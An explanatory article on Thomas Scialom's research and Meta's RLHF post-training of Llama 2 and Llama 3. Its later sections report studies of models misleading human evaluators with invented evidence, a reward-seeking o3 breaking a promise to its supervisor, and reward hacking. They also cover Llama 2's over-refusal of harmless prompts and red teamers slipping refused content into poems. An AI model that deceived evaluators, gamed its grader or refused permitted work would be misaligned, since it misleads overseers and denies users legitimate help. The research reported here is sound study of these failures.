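# Thomas Scialom on RLHF and post-training for Meta's open Llama models

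## Who is Thomas Scialom, and what did he work on before Llama 2?

Thomas Scialom is a French research scientist who helped lead the training that turned Meta's Llama language models into chat assistants. He is the last author of the paper on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. In July 2024, the hosts of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, introduced him as the leader of this work for Llama 2 and then Llama 3, though large teams built both models. Leiser, in *Llama 2, Llama 3, Agents & AGI with Thomas Scialom*, gives his title as Senior Staff Research Scientist at Meta. The April 2026 conference slides for *GAIA2*, a test for AI agents by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), list him as last author. His account matters because few people in his position have given one. He told Latent Space that when his team started on Llama 2, no company with a working chat model had published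 the details of its training.

Such a model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. If someone then types "Why is the sea salty?", the model may well continue with "Why is the sky blue? Why do onions make us cry?", because lists of questions are common on the web. It has probably learned the facts about salt, but it has no habit of answering. Post-training is all the later training that gives it this habit. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a good answer, known as a demonstration, about rivers carrying minerals to the sea, and the model learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers and a person marks the better one. Many thousands of these choices, known as preference data, are used to train a second model, the reward model,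 which gives any answer a numerical score. Further training then makes the chat model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Llama is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters. A geography teacher could run it on a school computer and, within the terms of the licence, train it further to give answers that suit twelve-year-olds.

### From trading to text generation

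Scialom began in finance, as a quantitative trader at the bank Société Générale. He says he became interested in machine learning around the time of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He took a six-month executive course that taught the standard methods of the day but, he told Latent Space, nothing about deep learning. Most of the people around him had doctorates, so he decided to do one too, at the firm reciTAL and Sorbonne University, through a French scheme that places a student in a company and a university at once. The company supplied the topic, generating text with reinforcement learning, and he claims no foresight ("I was not like a visionary"). He started two weeks before Google's BERT, a pre-trained language model that soon changed the field. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), he recalled that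 his early summaries amounted to three meaningless words.

Summarisation models at the time mostly learned by copying. The model saw a news article together with a summary that a person had written, and adjusted its parameters to make each successive word of that summary more probable. This treats one summary as correct when many others would do. Reinforcement learning allows the model to write a whole summary of its own and to learn from a score. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used a common version of the method. The model writes one summary by always taking its most probable next word and another by random sampling, and a scoring function r rates both. Training then minimises

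(r(greedy) − r(sampled)) × log p(sampled),

where p is the probability the model gives to the sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative and training makes that summary more likely; if it scores lower, less likely.

The results therefore depend on r, and the usual choice, ROUGE, was poor. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low, and a model can raise its score by matching phrases without writing readable sentences. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues had trained a model on ROUGE alone, and people rated its summaries below those of a model trained only by imitation. When Scialom and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of summaries of 100 articles, ROUGE correlated only weakly with the ratings. The rank correlation for the ROUGE-L version was 0.13 for readability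 and 0.18 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score based on answering questions reached 0.33 and 0.31.

He developed the idea in *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021), which needs no reference summary. One model generates questions from a text and a second model answers them. To measure precision, or whether the summary is true to the source article, the second model uses the article to answer questions generated from the summary, and the method measures how much its answers overlap with those from the summary. Recall, or whether the summary covers the article's important content, is the share of questions generated from the article that the model can answer using the summary. Another component, trained on summaries by news editors, gives more weight to questions that can usually be answered from such summaries. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and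 recall, which stays low if either is low.

One of their examples is an article about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. The system generates a question from the article, asking where the Changing of the Guard took place. A faithful summary yields the answer "Buckingham Palace". A summary that moves the event to St James's Palace yields the wrong answer, and one that leaves out the place yields none. ROUGE would give the first two summaries similar scores, since they differ by only a couple of words. Across four qualities that experts had rated, QuestEval's average correlation with the human ratings was 33.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 11.8 for ROUGE with a single reference and 22.2 with eleven. QuestEval was a large improvement on ROUGE, which was a weak standard, but it was still far from able to replace a human reader.

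Scialom's other approach was to let a neural network learn the score. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce text and a discriminator to tell that text from human writing. In *ColdGANs*, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), the generator received a reward of 1 when the discriminator classified its text as human and 0 otherwise. Earlier GANs for text had done worse than plain imitation, and Scialom and colleagues traced much of the trouble to sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far a model strays from its most probable words. At the default temperature, the generator strayed often, and a discriminator trained on the results misjudged the generator's most probable text, which is the text a user would see, rating it on average as 76% likely to be human. Scialom and colleagues instead sampled at low, or "cold", temperatures and corrected for the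 change by weighting each sample by the ratio of its ordinary probability to its probability under cold sampling.

On news summaries, a small model scored 42.3 on ROUGE after imitation, 39.0 after ordinary adversarial training and 42.6 after the cold version. The gain over imitation was slight, and the group distrusted ROUGE, so they also used human raters. Their second task was question generation, in which a model writes a question to fit a given passage and answer. Three professional English speakers rated a larger model's questions 4.36 out of 5 for fluency after the cold version, up from 3.80 after imitation alone, but the score for answerability slipped from 4.11 to 4.01.

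In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had used human judgements as the reward. Scialom and colleagues acknowledged that this worked very well but called it "obviously not a viable solution in practice". Scialom later explained to Latent Space that academics couldn't pay for annotation on that scale, so he looked for a way to simulate it. He now describes the GAN papers as RLHF with a synthetic human in the loop, and jokes that they would have collected far more than their ten to fifty citations under that name.

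Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that the mathematics and implementation of RLHF are very close to those of training with a discriminator. He sees a difference in aim, because RLHF can make a model better than its best human annotators. Training with a discriminator limits a model to the level of human writing, because text gets the top score once the discriminator cannot distinguish it from a person's. In RLHF, annotators choose between outputs, so they can prefer a poem that they could never have written.

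### Learning from instructions

Scialom was also interested in languages other than English. During his doctorate he worked on MLSUM, a multilingual summarisation dataset. Before joining Meta he also started work on BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, though he describes his part in it as minor.

By 2022 many researchers were using instruction tuning, a form of SFT in which every task is phrased as a request in ordinary language. A model trained this way can often do tasks it wasn't trained on, but training it further on new tasks tends to make it forget the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) took T0, a public model trained on 50 datasets, and taught it eight new tasks one after another, including writing haiku, simplifying text and composing tweets in the style of a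 given author. To prevent forgetting, they used a simple method called rehearsal, which mixes a small share of the data from all the earlier tasks into the training data for each new one.

With no rehearsal, the model lost its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. With 0.25% of the old data it was almost stable, and with 1%, or 1,000 examples per dataset, it was stable. At the end of the sequence, the 11-billion-parameter version kept 99.8% of the best performance it could reach when trained on each task alone, and the 3-billion version kept 98.0%. Scialom had earlier used the same proportion in ColdGANs, where 1% of old samples kept the discriminator from forgetting earlier states of the generator. The three researchers' experiments suggested that the model's stability came from pre-training rather than from its size or instruction tuning.

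A harder problem was where to get the instructions. Academic datasets covered standard exercises such as summarisation and question answering, which are a small part of what people ask for, and Meta's researchers lacked the real customer requests that OpenAI had. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 invent the instructions. They showed it three example tasks and had it produce a fourth, using five different sets of three. The whole process required 15 examples and about an hour of human work. They sampled the tasks with a good deal of randomness for variety, then had the model answer each one with its most probable words for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples, and automatic rephrasing brought the total to 240,670.

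Of 200 examples that the team checked by hand, only 113 (56.5%) were correct. Even so, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the data beat two established instruction-tuned models, T0++ and Tk-Instruct, on several benchmarks. It also scored 18 points higher on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 16 points higher on LMentry, a set of elementary language tasks, than a matched model trained on a large human-made collection. Variety evidently mattered more than correctness here. But the "almost no human labor" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the new dataset and leaves out the human work behind OpenAI's model. Scialom made a similar point in 2023, when he called the method a kind of distillation from a more capable model and a temporary solution for people who had no such model of their own. He gave this as one reason Meta collected its own data for Llama 2.

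### Galactica

His first large project at Meta was a language model for science. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) lists him fourth of nine authors. Most of the nine came from Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought that links research papers to their software. They wanted a single model that could replace the search engine as researchers' way into the literature. Its largest version had 120 billion parameters. The training text was small and carefully chosen for the time, with 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Special markers set off citations, chemical formulae and protein sequences, so that the model could learn, for instance, to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point. In a test of recalling equations, it scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It also solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition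 mathematics, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM.

Meta put a demo of Galactica online in November 2022 and took it down on 17 November, after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The main complaint was that the model wrote false things in the style of a textbook. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers who had asked it about their own fields reported that it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that the tool was useless for explaining anything if only an expert could catch its errors, and that it would make fake papers easier to produce. People also complained about the filters. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* quotes the computer scientist Willie Agnew, who got no results for "queer theory",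 "racism" or "AIDS". Meta said it had paused the demo, and it left the model available to researchers.

Scialom blames two mistakes. The first was presenting Galactica as a model that answers questions when it was only pre-trained. Tasks phrased as prompts made up just 0.3% of its training tokens. The second was the web page, which he said "overclaim[ed] a bit" by suggesting that the model could write a paper. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, similarly told VentureBeat that people had expected a product and got a research project, and that it had come without a guide to responsible use.

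Ross Taylor, who led Galactica, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that he doubted RLHF would have saved the project, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election and were unwilling to forgive it. He also said the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 to make the prose livelier, which made the model invent citations more often.

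ChatGPT appeared two weeks later, invented facts just as confidently, and became one of the fastest-growing services ever. This doesn't settle the disagreement between Scialom and Taylor, because ChatGPT had the instruction training that Galactica lacked and also came from a company with fewer past controversies. It does suggest that instruction training helps a model respond to what people ask but doesn't fix what the critics minded most, which was that the responses could be false.

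Scialom was by then working on a version with that training, Galactica Instruct, which he calls Meta's first annotation project for RLHF. Taylor confirms that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor where scientists write papers. A user could tell the model to swap two columns of a table, or ask for a paper on bias in language models and have the reference inserted. Scialom says he tested it inside Overleaf and that it worked very well, but after the backlash Meta did not release it, so outsiders could not check.

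ChatGPT's arrival had meanwhile made a chat model one of the company's main priorities. Colleagues in Paris had just built the first Llama, which gave the team a stronger pre-trained model to start from. They had no published guide to the scale of the job, and Scialom recalls that they did not know whether they would need a hundred thousand human annotations, a million or ten million.

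## How was Llama 2-Chat trained, and why does he prefer comparisons to written answers?

The team collected 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model and its chat version, Llama 2-Chat. Scialom told Latent Space that he had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and had first planned to buy another 100,000 demonstrations and only a few comparisons.

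### Collecting the data

The team started with public collections of instructions and answers. These contained millions of examples but lacked the variety and quality that a chat model needs, and a few thousand commissioned examples gave better results. For one of these, an annotator wrote a prompt asking for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, then wrote the poem. Scialom later recalled the total commissioned as "like 10,000 examples". The actual total was higher, but still far smaller than the number of comparisons.

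For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and picked the better one. The annotator also rated the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and got faster. The prompts started simple and became harder.

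The weekly schedule mattered because a reward model is reliable only on the sort of answers it was trained on. As the chat model improves, its answers change and their scores become less reliable, so each new round of training needed fresh comparisons of the latest models' answers. The team cited a 2020 paper by Scialom and colleagues on this danger, and the discriminators in his GAN work had had a similar problem. The annotators' job also got harder, and the share of pairs they could barely tell apart rose sharply over the 14 batches.

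### The reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the chat model, with its last layer changed so that it produces a single score instead of a next word. This gives it the same knowledge as the chat model. A judge that knew less might reward invented facts. For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where r is the score of an answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. With m = 0, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With m = 1, σ(−0.2) is 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

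The team tried margins from 0 for the closest pairs to 1 for pairs rated "significantly better", and a second set three times as large. Both helped only slightly. On held-out comparisons, the reward model matched the annotator's choice 62.5% of the time without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. Guessing would give 50%. The final reward model for helpfulness (the team trained a separate one for safety) reached 63.2%. It matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but on only 54.7% of the closest ones, where people also disagree more with each other.

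### From scores to a chat model

The team's main method was rejection sampling. The largest model (70 billion parameters) wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the model on the highest-scoring one as if a person had written it. The smaller models were trained on the large model's best answers. The team made five versions this way and noticed that the third, trained only on samples from the second, had become worse at rhyming. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this, much as rehearsal had countered catastrophic forgetting in Scialom's earlier work.

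Late in the process the team added PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF. Rejection sampling draws many answers from a fixed model and then trains on the best. PPO draws one answer per prompt, adjusts the model according to the score, and draws the next answers from the adjusted model. It seeks the highest average value of

r(p, g) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

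where r(p, g) is the rescaled score for answer g to prompt p, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before PPO. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the answers π gives, of log(π(g | p)/π₀(g | p)). If π is about 22,000 times as likely as π₀ to give a particular long answer, the logarithm is 10, and with β = 0.01, the value for the smaller models, that answer costs 0.1. The larger models had β = 0.005.

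The penalty keeps training stable and limits reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. For example, if annotators had tended to pick longer answers, the reward model might have learned to favour length, and without a penalty the chat model could have raised its score by padding its answers. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about five and a half minutes on the largest model, for a total of roughly 18 to 37 hours.

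The early RLHF models also stopped following standing instructions, such as "act as Napoleon", after a few turns. The team fixed this with a method called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message, sampled the model's answers, and then trained on those conversations with the instruction left only in the first message. One test measured whether the model's answers still reflected an assigned persona or hobby. Without Ghost Attention, accuracy fell from 100% at turn 2 to 10% at turn 4 and zero at turn 6. With it, accuracy was still 100% at turn 20.

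The team also found that when they raised the temperature, the RLHF models still gave varied responses to creative prompts such as "Write a poem", but increasingly gave the same answer each time to factual questions such as what a country's capital is. The team knew of no earlier report of this effect.

### The case for comparisons

Scialom and many of his colleagues had good reason to trust demonstrations at first, because a demonstration gives the model a target for every word, while a comparison of two long answers shows only which one a person preferred. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that with an infinite budget he would probably have chosen demonstrations, and that he saw RLHF as the option he could afford at scale.

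He changed his mind a few weeks into the project, when the team compared the annotators' answers with the model's. "Most of the time the model was better," he told Latent Space. He first suspected bad annotators, but when he looked closer, he found that the model was good. *Llama 2* makes a weaker claim, that in a check of 180 examples the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. Even that is a good reason to stop paying for written answers, because a model that already writes as well as the annotators has little to gain by imitating them.

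His explanation is that imitation copies people's mistakes along with their best work. In his example, 5% of human answers are great, about half are middling and some contain errors, and a model trained on them produces roughly the same mixture. But if the model writes ten answers, the chance that at least one is great is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Training on a great answer makes similar ones more likely in the next round. Bad answers disappear even faster. If one answer in twenty is bad, both answers in a pair are bad only once in 400 pairs, so a judge who always picks the better one removes nearly all of them. The team saw the low end of its score distribution shrink from version to version.

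His other point is that annotators can judge poems they can't write. His usual example is a haiku about language models, and he extends the point to medicine, where a doctor who sometimes makes a wrong diagnosis can often recognise the better of two diagnoses.

Asked how much of the improvement in post-training came from RLHF rather than demonstrations, Scialom said "100%", which is too strong. In the same answer, he said RLHF can't begin until demonstrations have turned the pre-trained model into some kind of chat model, and the team published no experiment in which it spent the same money on demonstrations instead. The arithmetic also works only if the judge can spot the great answer, but the reward model disagreed with annotators on more than a third of pairs. And the model must be able to produce a good answer before anyone can select it. If only one answer in a thousand is right, ten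 samples will contain a right one about 1% of the time.

### What changed in Llama 3

Llama 3's pre-trained model needed examples of good answers before RLHF could start, and Scialom reasoned that human-written ones would be worse than Llama 2-Chat's. He told Latent Space that the team so had Llama 2 answer the prompts, and that Llama 3's post-training had "almost" no human-written answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) doesn't mention this use of Llama 2 in its post-training chapter, so the claim relies on his account.

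The paper supports the "almost". Most of the training data came from models, with "small amounts of human-curated data". Human annotations made up 2.4% of the non-English fine-tuning data. People still did a great deal of other work, such as writing prompts, comparing answers and correcting some of them, and Meta relied on them heavily to teach the model to use tools.

The team ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, it sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest and used it for SFT. With 30 samples, the chance of a great answer rises from Scialom's figure of 40% to 79%. The team dropped the margin from the ranking loss because it helped less as the data grew.

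It also replaced PPO with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]).

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, but an answer's score is now how much more likely the model has become to give it. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with Meta's setting of β = 0.1. The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so a model could lower its loss while making both answers less likely. Meta added a term that favors keeping the chosen answer probable. In the team's tests, DPO needed less computing power than PPO on large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

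The other addition was human edits, for cases where choosing between the model's own answers is not enough. Scialom calls this method "teacher critic". When both answers to a coding question are bad, the annotator corrects the better one, which gives the model an example it could not have produced by sampling. In practice, annotators also improved good answers, and the reward model learned to rank the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one.

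### When people prefer the wrong answer

Pleasing readers is nearly the whole aim of a haiku, but on a factual question people's preferences are useful only if they can tell a correct answer from a convincing one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they can't. They taught the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, before any chat training, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward model built from people's preferences. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide whether an answer was right.

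After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the answers, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model made up more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong choice.

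Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and ten students who had ten minutes per program. A pilot study had shown that people usually try two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and the students accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

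The models were small, and the evaluators were hurried and judged one answer at a time rather than comparing two. Still, the result shows a gap in Scialom's argument, because being able to choose the better poem doesn't mean someone can judge an answer that takes an hour to check. It also makes the Llama 2 team's checks for reward hacking less reassuring. The team compared its reward model with human ratings and with a second reward model trained on public preference data, and saw no sign of reward hacking. Both checks rely on human judgement, so neither would catch answers that mislead people.

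### Answers that a computer can check

Scialom had considered code a possible exception. He told Latent Space that, because a program is either correct or not, his intuition was to have people write good code for the model to imitate. But people make mistakes in code too, they prefer some correct programs to others, and comparisons are cheaper, so he thought RLHF was generally better. Both methods rely on people, but a computer can often check code better.

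Llama 3 already used this. Training the largest model on its own code didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse. The team then had the model write solutions and tests, ran them, and returned any error messages so that it could try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Only dialogues that passed every check went into a set of about one million for SFT. For mathematics, the team kept worked solutions that reached the right answer. Scialom described a similar idea for the future, in which a model predicts the result of a sum, checks it with a calculator and trains on any mistake.

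Other developers have since used such checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. This removes human judges, who can be persuaded, but a model can still learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies on two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

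A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had evidently made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewarded. The experiment was about automated graders, so it is only indirect evidence about human comparisons, but it suggests that replacing people with tests solves only part of the problem.

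Open-weight developers have kept much of the Llama 2 recipe but changed how answers are scored. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek started with a few thousand demonstrations, used rejection sampling between rounds of reinforcement learning, and used reward models based on preferences for open-ended requests. For mathematics and code, it checked answers with rules and tests, partly because learned reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking. It replaced PPO with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each one according to how its score compares with the group's average.

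## How did the team trade helpfulness against safety, and did it go too far?

The Llama 2 team wanted its chat model to be both helpful and safe, but these aims can conflict. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless. Adding detail makes an answer about tax law more helpful, but it makes an answer about tax evasion more harmful. The team expected a single reward model to fail to separate the two aims, so it trained one for helpfulness and another for safety.

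For the safety model, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer and picked the safer of two replies. In 18% of the pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time, only slightly more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The gap was wider on pairs where the annotators had rated one answer significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%). The team also added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

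### Combining the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Both models give scores between 0 and 1, and the team chose between them with a simple rule:

R = the safety score, if the prompt has a "risky" tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = the helpfulness score, otherwise

*Llama 2* gives both scores for some of the answers it prints, and three of them show how the rule works. One user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the model refuses. The refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If the prompt has a tag, the reward is 0.95 and training encourages the refusal. Another user, who is taking part in a comedy roast, asks for "spicy" jokes, and a test version of the model, trained with only 1% of the safety data, supplies an insult about someone's mother. That answer scores 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The reward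 is 0.05 even without a tag, because the safety score is below the threshold. A third user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and gets a full explanation, which scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its safety score is above the threshold, so the reward is 0.98 unless the prompt has a tag, in which case it is 0.21.

The team then applied log(R/(1 − R)) to each reward R, which undoes the step that had squeezed rewards into the range from 0 to 1, and rescaled the result. Before rescaling, 0.95 becomes 2.94 and 0.05 becomes −2.94.

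At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged in a test were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe ones. The rule was therefore fairly lenient on untagged prompts, but it was strict on tagged ones because helpfulness didn't count at all. Refusing a harmless question that had been tagged by mistake didn't lower the model's reward, and this probably trained it to refuse any prompt that looked risky.

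### Teaching the model to refuse

Safety training began with demonstrations. Annotators wrote prompts that combined a risky topic, such as theft, self-harm or medical advice, with a style of asking, such as role play or a false premise, and then wrote safe answers. Under the guidelines, they had to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add useful information where possible. After a few thousand demonstrations the team switched entirely to RLHF, for much the same reason as with helpfulness: the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. An early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, while the final version refused and explained why.

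The team also used context distillation, which resembles its Ghost Attention method. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, collected the model's answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This made answers to harmless prompts worse. When a user asked why people assumed the user liked fried chicken, the model discussed possible reasons, including racial stereotypes, but with context distillation it lectured the user about making assumptions and never answered. The team therefore applied the method only to risky prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety model scored it above the old one.

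More than 350 people worked as red teamers, whose job is to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found, for instance, that early versions would often put in a song or poem what they otherwise refused to write. The team trained the models on these findings and repeated the exercise over several months. For the 7-billion-parameter model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked on the one before. The team tested only for harmful answers in English, although some of the prompts were in other languages.

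### Adding safety data in steps

To test whether safety training made the model less helpful, the team trained six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose sharply and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which the team attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

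False refusals on ordinary prompts from the helpfulness test set increased from one case to eight, or from 0.006% to 0.05%. The team also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words, and the false refusal rate on these rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it treated the name as a reference to a drug. It also refused to help with "a bomb drink" for a party.

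The comedy roast prompt shows the change. When trained with 1% of the safety data, the model told the jokes. With 25%, it objected but offered some gentler ones, and the answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness. With all of the data, it offered no jokes and scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. By the team's own measure, the last three-quarters of the safety data made this answer less helpful and hardly any safer.

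An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss this sort of damage, because few of them contain words like "crack" or "bomb". The damage matters more to some users than others, such as programmers, who routinely write about killing processes and executing commands.

### Comparisons with other models

People preferred Llama 2-Chat to most of its rivals. The team compared it with ChatGPT, then running a version of GPT-3.5, on 1,917 single prompts and 2,256 longer conversations, with three annotators judging each pair of answers. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost about 32.5%. The margins over open models were wider. The 34-billion version won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size, and the 7-billion version won 60% against MPT-7B-chat.

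The tie with ChatGPT was fragile. ChatGPT came without a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation, so the team gave it the one they used for Llama. When they removed that prompt from ChatGPT, Llama's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a bigger change than the gap between the two models. Annotators also agreed with one another less on this comparison than on comparisons with a clear winner. The team acknowledged that 4,000 prompts can't represent real use, that the prompts included no coding or reasoning, and that annotators judged only the last answer in a conversation. Leaving out coding was a serious omission, since Scialom later named weak coding as one of the two main complaints about the model.

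To test safety, the team used 1,351 single prompts and 623 conversations designed to provoke harmful answers. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than the other models', but the raters applied Meta's own content standards, which the team said probably favoured its model. Llama's weakest category was unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Counting missing disclaimers against an answer may help explain why the finished model lectured people.

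### The complaint that it was too safe

Users began to complain soon after the release. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Scialom gave the example of someone who asks how to kill a script (stop a computer program) and is told that killing is wrong. He blamed the system prompt: "If you remove it, the model is actually better."

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2 with and without its default system prompt. They wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in the game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions in similar words. They read every answer and recorded whether the model refused fully, refused partly or complied. In a partial refusal, the model might call killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggest ways to do it.

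| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal | Unsafe questions: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B with system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
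| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Scialom was right that removing the prompt helped. Full refusals of safe questions fell by almost two-thirds, and the model still didn't fully comply with any unsafe ones. By then, Meta had dropped the prompt from its recommended settings in response to an earlier version of this study and other criticism.

Even without the prompt, the model refused nearly 30% of the safe questions at least in part, and it was inconsistent. It explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but wouldn't help someone beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that this was not "appropriate or ethical". Röttger and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to react to particular words, perhaps because words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in its safety training. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the training data. They chose questions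 likely to cause mistaken refusals, so their percentages don't show how often the model refused ordinary users.

### Starting strict

Scialom considers the strictness a success. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that nobody had released an open chat model on this scale before, so "I prefer to be on the side that it's too safe". Later releases could lower the level of safety if necessary.

The argument has some force, because a company can release a looser model after a strict one but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Röttger and colleagues also think some false refusals can be worth accepting. For example, a model that refuses to describe violence in fiction is harder to trick with a request disguised as fiction.

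However, this defence holds only if the extra refusals made the model safer, and many of them seem not to have. Without the system prompt, Llama fully refused far fewer safe questions and still refused almost as many unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused about as many unsafe questions as Llama did without the prompt, and far fewer safe ones, so a model could do well on both. Meta also released the pre-trained Llama 2 at the same time, with no safety tuning, and someone with bad intentions could start from that. The chat model's strictness mainly affected people who used it unmodified. For them it could prevent accidental harm, such as careless medical advice, but it also produced the refusals they complained about.

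Later models were less restrictive, at least in part. For Llama 3, the team measured false refusals alongside violations from the start and trained the model on borderline prompts with helpful answers. One of its test prompts was about how to "steal the spotlight from my bestie". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, larger models were better at telling borderline requests from harmful ones, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe.

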